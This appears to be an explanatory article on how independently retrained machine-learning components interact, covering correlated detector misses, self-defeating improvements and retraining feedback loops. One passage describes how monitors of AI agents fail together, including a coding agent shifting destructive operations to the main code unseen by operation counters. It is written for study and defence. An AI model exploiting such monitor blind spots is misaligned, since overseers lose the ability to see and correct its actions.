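# Emergent behaviour in systems of independently updated machine-learning components

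## Components, updates and the ways they affect one another

In a system of independently updated machine-learning components, emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that appears when the owners of its models retrain or replace them one at a time, and that tests of the individual models do not reveal. A component is a learned model, together with its thresholds and input settings, that someone can retrain or replace without changing the rest of the system. An update is independent if the component's owner decides on it and tests it without the owners of the other components.

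Systems of this kind are common. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo contains 18 learned models, according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), an essay on why such models combine badly. Security systems are the main example here because attackers look for whatever gets past every detector at once. They will eventually exploit a gap that would hardly matter in a film recommender.

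### An email service with four owners

A small invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. An email service filters incoming messages with four parts:

| Part | What it does | Owner | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link detector | Scores the links in a message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious) | An outside vendor | Daily |
| Attachment detector | Scores attached files on the same scale | The email company's malware team | Weekly |
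| Combiner | Turns the two scores into one | The mail-filtering team | Every three months |
| Automatic response | Quarantines messages whose combined score is high enough | Security operations | Monthly, when it refits its cut-off |

To retrain a detector, its owner fits it again on newer messages, each labelled harmful or harmless. The owner then tests the old and new versions on messages left out of training, and ships the new version if it does better.

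The service quarantines a message if its score is at or above a set value, called the threshold. A miss is a harmful message that scores below the threshold and reaches the inbox. A false alarm is a harmless message that scores at or above the threshold and is quarantined. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day, 100 of them harmful, and the service misses 10 of the harmful messages and quarantines 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The miss rate is then 10 per cent and the false-alarm rate 1 per cent. Even at these rates, the quarantine holds more harmless messages (99) than harmful ones (90), because harmless mail is so much more common.

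Averages also don't show how an update affects particular messages. Suppose a new version misses 8 of the same 100 harmful messages instead of 10. It may have caught seven of the ten old misses and let through five messages that the old version stopped. Those five are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A harmless message that the new version starts to quarantine is also a negative flip. The owner's test shows a net gain of two, but a sender who keeps trying variants may care more about the five harmful messages that now get through.

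Owners retrain often despite this risk because their systems keep meeting new inputs. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that a system working in an open world will meet things that were absent from its training data, so its operators need a standing process for collecting examples of them and retraining. In security, attackers create new inputs deliberately. They register new web addresses and repack their files because the old ones have stopped working, so training examples soon go out of date. An owner who waited for three other owners to approve each update would leave the system exposed to each new attack for longer, which makes the side effects of independent updates hard to remove.

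### Three routes of coupling

Coupling is any route by which one component affects another. The email service has three of them.

*Outputs used as inputs.* The combiner reads the two detectors' scores. Suppose its training has settled on a weighted sum,

combined score = 0.7 × link score + 0.3 × attachment score,

and the response quarantines at 0.6. A phishing message, which tries to trick its reader into giving up a password, arrives with a malicious link and a harmless PDF. The link detector gives the link 0.8 and the attachment detector gives the PDF 0.2. The combined score is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the message goes into quarantine. Then the malware team ships a better attachment detector, which gives the same PDF 0.05. That is closer to the truth, since the PDF is harmless. The combined score falls to 0.575 and the message reaches the inbox. Both detectors judged their own part of the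 message correctly, and the service misses an attack that it used to stop. Retraining the combiner or lowering the threshold could repair this particular fault; with a self-defeating improvement, the harm persists even after the dependent model's owner has retrained it.

One component's outputs can become another's labels or training data. The malware team takes its examples of malicious files from the quarantine, which is convenient and always up to date. But 99 of the day's 189 quarantined messages were harmless. When the vendor's link detector wrongly flags the payment link in an ordinary invoice, the invoice is quarantined and enters the attachment detector's training data as a malicious file. The effect appears at the next weekly retraining, when nobody may have changed anything about links for hours. If the retrained detector then helps fill the quarantine, the errors can reinforce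 themselves (a retraining loop).

*Actions that change a shared environment.* Components can affect one another through a shared environment without passing any data between them. Suppose the link detector improves and the response quarantines more messages with malicious links. The senders notice that links no longer work and move their attacks into attachments. The attachment detector's miss rate then rises, although its owner did nothing and its code and inputs are the same as before. This is a detection-response loop, in which detections change the response and the response changes what there is to detect. Kästner and colleagues describe a household example with no opponent. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window each do their job, but the fan carries the heater's warm air out through the window. An engineer would need the layout of the house and a model of its air currents,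 as well as the specifications of the three devices, to foresee this.

Some of these routes are easier for an owner to find than others. Anyone who inspects the code can see that one program reads a score from another. An owner can trace where last week's labels came from only if someone kept records of the data's history. Coupling through the environment does not appear on any system diagram.

### Entanglement and its relatives

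Engineers described most of these problems more than a decade ago. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their work at Google to argue that learned models are easy to deploy but hard to maintain. Technical debt is the extra work that engineers create for later by moving fast now. The paper describes debt that arises from interactions between the parts of a system, so reviewing the code of any one part will not reveal it.

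A model that takes in features x₁ to xₙ learns to use each in the presence of the others, so a shift in the values of x₁ can change the best use of all the rest. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this entanglement and summarises it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle it applies to thresholds, sampling methods and learning settings as well as to inputs. Models can also be entangled with one another, so that changing one changes how well another works. Combinations of models often do well because the models err on different cases. If one model improves but its remaining errors coincide more closely with those of the others, the combination can get worse.

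A correction cascade is one way to create such dependence. A team that has a model for problem A needs one for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Another team may then build a third on top of the second. The email company might do this by training an invoice-fraud filter that adjusts the combiner's score. This is quick, but every later change to the combiner disturbs the filter. Sculley and colleagues warn that such cascades can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate harms the whole system.

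A model may have undeclared consumers, which are systems that read its output, perhaps from a log file, without its owner's knowledge. If the billing department uses a mail filter's combined scores to decide which new customers look like spammers, the mail-filtering team can break the billing process without knowing it exists. Two systems can also influence each other only through their effects on the world, which is called a hidden feedback loop. The 2015 paper gives the example of stock-market models at two investment companies. An improvement or a bug in one model changes its bids, which change the prices the other responds to.

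Sculley and colleagues also identified independent ownership as part of the problem. When one group owns a signal and another group's model uses it, the signal may change at any time, and they warn that even improvements can do harm. For example, if a signal's scores are consistently too high or too low, the model that uses them fits itself to the error, and correcting the scores without notice can make its output worse. This happened with the PDF in the email example, where the old detector scored harmless files too high and the combiner had come to rely on that error.

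The paper reports the experience of people who ran such systems at scale, which is valuable, but it has no data on how often updates caused harm or how much. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes it as a conceptual essay. Later research has mostly studied other problems. According to a second paper by the same group, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), 27 of those 60 studies report data problems such as unstable inputs, but only nine report hidden feedback loops, six undeclared consumers, four correction cascades and four entanglement.

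That second paper applies these ideas to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by calling other software. Entanglement becomes tight dependence among agents that share memory and tools, undeclared consumers become agents that rely on one another's output without an agreed format, and hidden feedback loops become agents that keep confirming each other's answers. The researchers developed this mapping by discussing it until they agreed, without measuring running systems. The paper also uses "correction cascade" to mean a fix or an error that spreads from one agent to the next, whereas in 2015 the term meant a model trained to correct another.

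Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, stay closer to the original but add that a company building on a language model rents it from a vendor, and the vendor updates it. A prompt that worked reliably before an update may work differently afterwards, even though the company has changed nothing. They call this dependency drift. The vendor's update is a clear example of an independent update, and it reaches many customers at once. They also describe prompt cascades, in which staff add one instruction after another ("do not promise refunds", "respond in JSON") until nobody can safely edit the whole prompt. Their one field case is an insurance workflow in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after the other, so a change to one step could mean checking the whole chain again.

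### Missing specifications

Ordinary software also has parts with different owners, and programmers replace those parts all the time. They can do this because each part has a specification, which states the correct output for any given input. Kästner and colleagues use tax software to show why specifications matter. One module computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income module, not the deductions module. Fixing the income module should not make the whole system less correct, though it may expose an existing bug elsewhere.

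They contrast this with a system that captions photographs, which other researchers analysed in 2017. One model lists the objects in the picture, a language model composes 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranking model picks one. The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it showed no blender. The object model had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had composed an odd sentence around it, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence from well down the language model's list. All three models contributed to the error, so it was unclear which one to repair. When the researchers corrected the object model's output by hand for another photograph, of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who was not in the picture. The language model worked tolerably well on imperfect lists, but nobody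 had specified what it should do with a perfect one.

For a learned model, the data serve as the specification. The National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete, since no one can collect an example of every possible input. In the email service, the malware team's test set shows whether the attachment detector separates malicious files from harmless ones. How low a harmless PDF scored also mattered to the combiner, but the test set specifies no lower limit because nobody on the team had reason to think one was needed.

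Conventional software has some of the same problems. Most of its specifications are informal or unwritten, and telephone engineers in the early 1990s already had trouble with features such as call forwarding and call waiting, which worked individually but competed for the same incoming call. Kästner and colleagues regard learned models as a harder case of this old problem, and they add that dividing a system into imperfectly separated parts usually works. It seems right to start by assuming that most independent updates, too, probably do no harm to the surrounding system. The open question is how often updates do cause harm, how serious it is and how easily it can be noticed.

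### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" can make these interactions sound more mysterious than they are. In the strong sense, a system's property is emergent if nobody could work it out even from complete knowledge of the parts. In the modest sense, it is emergent if nobody would find it by examining or testing the parts separately, though testing or analysing the assembled system might well reveal it.

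John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is sceptical of the strong meaning when it is applied to engineered systems. In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he asks whether system failures are "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that they are probably just unexpected. He attributes them to ignorance of what the parts can do, how they interact, or what people will turn out to want from the whole. In his scheme for the interactions, engineers verify that parts A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When all three run together, some behaviour of C disturbs the work of A and B, and P fails although every part behaves as it should. The scheme describes the message with the PDF if A is the combiner, B is the link detector, C is the attachment detector and P is "phishing links go to quarantine".

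Exact specifications do not remove the problem either. Xu, in *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, calls a security property emergent if the underlying components do not possess it, and gives an example from cryptography. Some joint computations are provably secure when their protocol runs alone but provably insecure when several protocols run at the same time, unless one adds assumptions, such as that most participants are honest. This is predictable in principle, since mathematicians proved it in advance, but they had to analyse the protocols running together to do so.

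Evidence about independently updated models concerns the modest meaning of "emergent". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. The behaviour counts as emergent relative to tests of that kind. Anyone who had run the new attachment detector with the old combiner on the right phishing message would have seen the score of 0.575. But that person would have needed access to another team's model and a reason to try that message, and would have had to keep testing as the models changed. The four owners of the email service make 91, 13, 3 and 1 updates over 13 weeks, or 108 in all. If no two coincide, each update puts into service a combination of versions that has never run before.

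## Theory: how better components can make a worse system

Suppose two detectors check every message and the service raises an alert if either fires. An attack gets through only if both miss it. Each detector misses 10 per cent of attacks, and the misses are independent, meaning that an attack missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to get past the other detector. So 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of attacks, reach the inbox.

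The two owners then retrain separately, but on the same shared set of labelled messages. Each detector now misses only 6 per cent of attacks. Unfortunately, one family of attacks, which makes up 5 per cent of the total, carries the label "harmless" in the shared set, and both detectors have learned to let it through. Five of each detector's six percentage points of misses therefore coincide, and the joint miss rate is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones:

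| What happens to 10,000 attacks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors catch the attack | 8,100 | 9,300 |
| Only detector A misses it | 900 | 100 |
| Only detector B misses it | 900 | 100 |
| Both miss it | 100 | 500 |

Each detector now misses 400 fewer attacks, but the service lets through five times as many. Before the update, 1,800 attacks got past exactly one detector and did no harm because the other caught them. Retraining mostly removed misses of this kind, but it added 400 attacks that get past both detectors. The owners' tests may even overstate the progress. If the test messages come from the shared set, the mislabelled family counts as harmless, and each detector appears to miss only about 1 per cent of attacks.

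### The term that separate tests leave out

For any two detectors,

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance of the misses.

The covariance measures how much more often the two detectors miss the same attack than they would by chance. In the example, it rises from 0 before the update to 0.05 − 0.0036 = 0.0464 afterwards, which is nearly all of the new joint miss rate. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies a formula of this form to pairs of intrusion detectors and concludes that evaluating each detector separately is not enough to evaluate the pair. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves the same relation for AI agents that back each other up.

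Without the covariance, the separate miss rates give only a range for the joint miss rate. It cannot be higher than the lower of the two rates or below zero (or below the sum of the rates minus 100 per cent, which matters only for very poor detectors). Two miss rates of 6 per cent allow any joint rate from 0 to 6 per cent, and two rates of 10 per cent allow any from 0 to 10 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the owners cannot tell from their test results whether the update helped.

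In this example, a small overlap is enough to cancel the benefit. The service gets worse once the detectors share more than one of the six percentage points of attacks that each misses, which corresponds to a correlation between the misses of about 0.11. (Correlation is covariance rescaled so that 0 means no association and 1 means that the detectors miss exactly the same attacks.) After retraining, the correlation is 0.82. If it had been 0.82 all along, the old pair would have let through 8.4 per cent of attacks and the update would have reduced that to 5 per cent. The harm therefore comes from the increase in correlation, and better training still helps correlated detectors as long as it does not make them more alike.

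Whether real updates do this is an empirical question, but models with a common origin can fail together. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one language model work in sequence, both failed on 90.0 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. For the retrained detectors, the figure is 71 per cent.

Assuming that misses are independent was also optimistic. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, and this alone makes misses coincide, even if the detectors have different owners and nothing in common. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard, and each detector misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones. Each then misses 10 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both miss 0.04 per cent of the easy attacks and 3.24 per cent of the hard ones. The average is 1.64 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if misses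 were independent across all attacks. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains shared failures by this kind of variation in failure probability from one operating condition to another.

The effect reverses if different attacks are hard for each detector. If A misses 2 per cent of malicious links and 18 per cent of malicious attachments, and B does the opposite, each still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, but only 0.36 per cent get past both. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two best detectors are therefore not necessarily the best pair. In the example with shared labels, replacing B with an old-fashioned detector that misses 10 per cent of attacks, independently of A, would reduce the joint miss rate from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

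Using several detectors can still be worthwhile. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written versions of conventional software, failures were quite strongly correlated across versions, yet systems that combined versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise describes the gains from diverse components as potentially significant but usually well below what they would be if the components failed independently.

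Overlap can also be useful. A harmless message causes a false alarm if either detector fires, so there are fewer false alarms when the detectors' errors coincide. Two detectors that each flag 2 per cent of harmless messages flag 3.96 per cent between them if their errors are independent, but only 2 per cent if the errors coincide completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in an agent that works through a task in steps. Errors that cluster on the same difficult tasks help if any failed step ruins the task, but hurt if the system fails only when every component fails. An update that makes two detectors more alike may therefore please the staff who deal with alerts, because they see fewer false alarms, while the additional missed attacks produce no alert.

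With three or more detectors, testing every pair is not enough to establish how often they all miss the same attack. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10 per cent of attacks and each pair jointly misses 1 per cent, as independent detectors would. The share of attacks that all three miss could still be anything from 0 to 1 per cent, whereas full independence would make it 0.1 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that fitting a standard statistical model to the pairwise results does not solve this. If the model's assumption about three-way overlap is wrong, more data only increases confidence in a wrong estimate. Measuring the triples helps. In a four-stage system they studied, the single and pairwise results could guarantee that every stage succeeds on about 25 per cent of tasks, and adding the three-way results raised that to about 41 per cent.

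### Better scores and an old cut-off

A blind spot can also open when a model ranks cases exactly as well as before. Suppose a malware model gives a score of 0.93 to each of 1,000 files, of which 850 are malicious. If the score were an accurate probability, it would be 0.85. Another team has written a rule that isolates any computer that receives a file scoring at least 0.9. The model's owner now recalibrates the scores to match the observed frequencies, so these files score 0.85 and no longer trigger the rule.

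The adjustment keeps all files in the same order, so tests of how well the model ranks malicious files above harmless ones give the same result as before, and tests of calibration give a better one. But the rule no longer fires on this group, and 850 malicious files that used to trigger it now go through. Sculley and colleagues warned of this kind of silent correction. Here the consumer of the signal is the simplest possible one, a fixed cut-off.

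Moving the cut-off to 0.85 restores the old behaviour, because the model still contains all the information it had. Whether to move it depends on why 0.9 was chosen. If the response team chose it because it caught the right files in last year's data, the cut-off was tuned to the model's error and needs to change when that error changes. If company policy is to isolate computers only when an attack is at least 90 per cent likely, the old system was breaking the policy and the new one follows it. The response team has to decide whether to move the cut-off, but when components are updated independently, it may not know that a decision is needed.

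### When retraining the downstream model does not help

The case is harder when the downstream owner does retrain. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an update a self-defeating improvement if the new version of a model does better on its own test, but at least one model that depends on it, directly or indirectly, does worse on its own test than before. This comparison comes after the dependent model's owner has retrained it on the new outputs with the same learning method. The test cases and scoring method stay fixed. The paper considers only systems in which outputs flow one way, without loops.

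To locate the damage, they split the downstream model's error into parts. It is easiest to see how by comparing the model with three better ones, here with invented error rates:

| Model for the downstream task | Error before | Error after | Name of the gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model, free to use the original data | 2% | 2% | |
| Best possible model that reads the upstream outputs | 5% | 4% | Upstream error |
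| Best model of the type the downstream team uses | 6% | 8% | Downstream approximation error |
| Model the team actually trained | 7% | 9% | Downstream estimation error |

In this case the new upstream outputs are more useful, and the upstream error falls from 3 percentage points to 2. But the downstream approximation error rises from 1 point to 4, and the deployed model gets worse. The three gaps add up to the trained model's distance from the best possible one, so at least one of them must rise in any self-defeating improvement.

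Upstream error rises if the update removes information that the downstream task needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs. An update might improve it by giving all dogs nearly the same internal representation, which would be useless to a downstream model that has to identify breeds. The upstream test would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't measure breed recognition. Retraining the downstream model cannot fix this, because the information is no longer in its input. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which techniques that made networks more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, made them worse starting points for other recognition tasks.

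Downstream approximation error rises if the better outputs require a type of model that the downstream team does not have. In the toy case, the upstream model predicts a position on a plane for each example, and the downstream model separates red points from green ones with a straight line. The old predictions are inaccurate, but a line separates the colours fairly well. The new predictions are closer to the true positions, where the boundary between the colours is curved, so even the best straight line makes more mistakes. A more flexible downstream model would fix this.

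Downstream estimation error rises if the team has the right type of model but too little data to find the best version of it. In this toy case, the downstream model can draw a curved boundary but has only six labelled examples to learn from. That is enough to learn the simple boundary that suits the old predictions, but not the more complicated one that suits the new predictions. Labelling more data would fix this.

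In a system with two upstream models, replacing the first can also turn the second from a good partner into a poor one, because the best partner for a model depends on what that model does. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss upstream compatibility error, the part of the upstream error that would disappear if the second model were the ideal partner for the first.

Two upstream models can work well together because their errors cancel out. In one toy case, two classifiers make opposite errors, and the downstream model can classify every point correctly from their yes-or-no outputs alone. If an error-free version replaces one of the classifiers, the outputs no longer contain enough information to do this, and the downstream model makes mistakes. This can happen only if the improved classifier's task differs from the downstream task, since otherwise the downstream model could copy the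 classifier's output.

Suppose one model estimates a computer's incoming network traffic, another estimates its outgoing traffic, and a third uses the total to look for data theft. The true values are 60 and 40 units, but the first two models count 7 outgoing units as incoming, so their estimates are 67 and 33. These errors cancel, so the total of 100 is correct. If a perfect model of incoming traffic replaces the first model, its estimate is 60 and the total falls to 93. Retraining the third model could correct for a constant error of 7, but not for one that varies unpredictably from computer to computer.

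In another toy case, the improved model exactly duplicates the other upstream model, so the downstream model gets the same view of each case twice instead of two different ones. Suppose detector A misses 10 per cent of attacks and detector B misses 6 per cent, independently, so that 0.6 per cent get past both. If A's owner switches to the product that B's owner already uses, A's miss rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.6 to 6 per cent. Retraining the downstream model cannot recover the lost information. Less extreme versions arise when models learn related targets. Wu and colleagues mention predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement and whether the user will buy the product, which are related because nobody buys without clicking first.

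Duplication and overlapping misses are closely related, but a learned combiner has one advantage over a rule that flags a message when either detector fires, which is that it can use the detectors' scores. An attack that scores just below both cut-offs may still score higher than almost all harmless messages, and a retrained combiner can use that difference. It can't do so if both detectors give the attack the same low scores as ordinary mail, as they probably would after learning that the attack's whole family is harmless.

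The decomposition is mathematically sound, but it cannot be used to predict which gap will grow or how often any of them will. The gaps are hard to measure directly in a running system because nobody knows the error of the best possible model. The decomposition is more useful as a guide to repairs, because a team that collects more data to fix an upstream error will waste its effort. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians, so the problem is not confined to drawings.

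### Why more monitors stop helping

Operators who worry about overlapping misses may decide to add monitors. Suppose N monitors each report a noisy reading of the same risk, and the operator averages the readings. Each reading has a variance, written σ², which measures how widely its errors scatter, and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. Then

variance of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

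The sum of the N readings has variance Nσ² from the separate errors plus N(N − 1)rσ² from the correlations between pairs. Averaging divides both by N², which gives a variance of σ²[r + (1 − r)/N]. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r does not change, so the variance never falls below rσ².

Averaging 100 monitors with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1 per cent of a single monitor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 44 per cent with five monitors, 33.5 per cent with 20 and 30.7 per cent with 100. Four monitors with independent errors would reduce it further than those 100, to 25 per cent.

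Updates can make this worse in the same way as they did for the two detectors. Suppose ten monitors have errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.1, so their average has a variance of 0.19. Their owners then retrain them on shared data, which reduces each monitor's variance to 0.6 but raises the correlation to 0.5. The variance of the average rises to 0.33, even though each monitor's variance has fallen by 40 per cent.

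*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, derives the same floor for monitors that watch AI agents. In its model, each monitor's noise has a part that all monitors share and a part of its own, and averaging removes only the second. In the paper's example, the monitors all read the same audit log, so a fifth monitor adds almost nothing, and an attacker who falsifies the log misleads all five.

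Nagaraj and Lee stress that detection is slow but not impossible along a direction in which monitors share noise, since repeated readings still accumulate evidence. The delay can still be serious. In their example of a trading agent, a faulty position takes 20 seconds to reach its limit, and monitors that check every tenth of a second need about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem. The time needed to gather evidence grows in proportion to the noise variance, so if the variance cannot fall below some minimum, neither can the delay.

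A different problem arises when no monitor observes a direction. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but do not record what the operations affect. If the agent switches from a scratch copy to the main code while keeping the count constant, and the switch affects nothing else the monitors observe, their readings contain no information about it. Adding more counters would not help, but one monitor that records the targets would be enough.

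Nagaraj and Lee checked their equations with simulations whose numbers they describe as illustrative. The paper therefore supports the existence of a floor wherever errors are correlated, but does not establish how high that floor is in any real group of monitors. The simple formula also assumes that every monitor has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. An operator who knows more about the shared noise can sometimes do better than a plain average, for instance by measuring the noise separately and subtracting it.

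### Predicting the result

All of these effects are predictable in principle, which fits well with Rushby's suspicion that emergent failures are merely unexpected. Anyone with the table of the two detectors' joint results could have calculated, before either update went into service, that missed attacks would rise from 100 to 500. Comparing the new malware scores with the cut-off of 0.9 would have shown that the rule would stop firing.

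Owners can get the joint results by running the models on the same cases and recording when they fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) does this for programs written by AI systems, following a classic software experiment by Knight and Leveson. It counts the test cases on which two or more versions fail and compares the count with what independent failures would produce. Even a small test can catch a big change. With 200 shared attacks, the expected number missed by both detectors is about two for the old pair and about ten for the retrained pair.

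Owners who cannot share their models can still narrow down the joint miss rate by sharing more detailed results. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. In the example where A is weak on attachments and B on links, owners who know only the overall miss rates of 10 per cent can be sure only that the joint rate is at most 10 per cent. Knowing the rates by type lowers that limit to 2 per cent, because the better detector for each type misses only 2 per cent of those attacks. If the misses are also independent within each type, the owners can calculate the joint rate of 0.36 per cent without running the detectors together.

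This would also work for the two retrained detectors, but only if their owners knew that the mislabelled family existed, tested it as a separate type and labelled it correctly. They could then predict a joint miss rate of 5 per cent, because each detector misses all of the family and about 1 per cent of everything else. The problem began because nobody had done these things. A joint test on the mislabelled data would also fail to reveal it, because the test would count the family as harmless mail that both detectors rightly let through.

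The results also go out of date. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their reliability guarantees hold only for the model versions, system arrangement and task mix that they tested. In security, the mix can change even if the models don't, because attackers choose it. If the senders of the mislabelled family notice that their messages get through, and the family grows from 5 to 30 per cent of all attacks, the joint miss rate rises to 30 per cent although neither detector has changed.

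## Theory: retraining loops and detection-response loops

Because attackers adapt to a detector, its owner often retrains on data that the detector itself has helped to shape. A small invented calculation shows what can follow. Each month, the email company forecasts the share of attacks that will use links and puts that share of its inspection effort into links. The harder it inspects links, the more senders switch to attachments:

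actual share of link attacks = 60% − 0.5 × forecast share.

The company first forecasts that 60 per cent of attacks will use links, but only 30 per cent do. It refits its model and forecasts 30 per cent, and the share rises to 45 per cent. The next forecasts are 45, 37.5 and 41.25 per cent, each half as far from 40 per cent as the one before. A forecast of 40 per cent is a stable point, because it produces a share of 40 per cent and refitting leaves it unchanged.

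If senders react more strongly, so that the actual share is 88% − 1.2 × forecast share, the stable point is still 40 per cent, but refitting moves the forecast away from it. If the company starts with a forecast of 41 per cent, its next forecasts are 38.8, 41.4 and 38.3 per cent, and the swings keep growing. Each new forecast fits the latest data perfectly, so the company is not making a statistical mistake.

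Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation its name and its basic theory. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once its owner has deployed it. The owner then retrains:

next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ).

A model is stable if retraining returns the settings it started from. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions. The first two concern the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope never changes abruptly. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that its graph against the settings curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount and so has a single lowest point. Third, the data must not shift too far when the settings change. If any of these conditions fails,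 retraining may never converge. In the forecasting example, the loss can be an ordinary squared error, which is smooth and strongly convex, so convergence depends only on how strongly the senders react. Retraining converges at a reaction strength of 0.5 and diverges at 1.2.

The forecasts in this example are self-defeating, because a high forecast leads to a low share, but predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost may cause the default. Retraining on that case would confirm the model's original prediction.

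### Stable points can be bad

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data that it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable model is the same however strongly the model affects its data, and its loss can exceed the lowest achievable loss by any amount. In another example, retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss. This happens when the model's effect on its data is below the limit for convergence but more than half of it, so the owner would see retraining converge as expected.

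Measured error may give no warning either. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems whose users act on predictions and so influence the next training set. If home buyers pay the price that a model recommends, for instance, the model is later trained on prices it helped to set. The paper tracks the distribution of the model's errors from one round to the next. It proves that the errors shrink to zero if this distribution stays under a curve that keeps narrowing, and spread without limit if it stays under a curve that keeps flattening.

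Veprikov and colleagues tested this with linear regression on two synthetic data sets of 2,000 cases each, replacing true values with the model's predictions, with or without added noise. When they replaced every value and added no noise, the measured errors fell towards zero. When they replaced every value and added noise with three times the variance of the model's error, the errors grew round after round. When they replaced one value in ten and added slightly less noise than the model's error, the errors changed little. Errors that shrink towards zero are more deceptive, because the model looks perfect when its owner tests it on its own predictions. Self-poisoning in detectors is similar, with wrong labels in place of wrong prices. The experiments used only linear models and artificial data, so they support the theorem but can't show how much reuse a deployed system would tolerate.

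### Several owners who retrain at once

When several owners deploy models in one environment, each owner's data depend on everyone's models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of navigation apps, whose routing recommendations jointly determine journey times. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general theory and distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. At a stable point, each model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. At a Nash equilibrium, no owner could do better by changing its model alone, even after accounting for how that change would alter the data. If independent retraining converges, it normally converges to a stable point, because each owner treats the latest data as given.

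Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in the preprint *The Reflexivity Threshold*, ask when retraining by several owners converges. For each pair of learners i and j, they define a as the most that a one-unit change in learner j's settings can alter the slope of learner i's loss, and μ as the minimum curvature of learner i's loss. A one-unit change in the settings that j deploys can therefore move the settings that minimise i's loss by at most a/μ. They put the ratios for all pairs into a table called the reflexivity matrix.

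Here is an invented matrix for two of the email service's components:

| | If the link detector moves by 1 | If the attachment detector moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Link detector's best setting moves by up to | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attachment detector's best setting moves by up to | 2.0 | 0 |

Suppose the link detector moves by one unit. At the next retraining, the attachment detector's best setting moves by up to 2 units, and at the retraining after that, the link detector's best setting moves by up to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 units. The disturbance is therefore multiplied by at most 0.8 over two rounds, which is equivalent to √0.8, or about 0.89, per round. This number is the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each round if every component reacts as strongly as the matrix allows and all the reactions add up.

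The strong influence of 2.0 does no lasting harm because the return influence is weak. With no return influence, the spectral radius would be zero however strongly the link detector affected the attachment detector, and both would settle once they had caught up with each other. Retraining can keep causing further disturbances only if the influences form a closed loop.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, the system has exactly one stable point and retraining reaches it from any starting point. The total excess loss also stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Excess loss is how much worse each deployed model does than the best model for its current data.

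But convergence can be slow. Reducing a disturbance to a thousandth of its size takes about 10 rounds at a spectral radius of 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and nearly 700 at 0.99. For owners who retrain monthly, 66 rounds is five and a half years, and other changes will almost certainly disturb the system again before then. Disturbances can also grow before they shrink, as when the link detector's move of 1 became 2. Retraining is also never exact, and if each round misses the best setting by a small amount while the system shrinks disturbances by 10 per cent a round, the models may end up as far as ten times that amount from the stable point.

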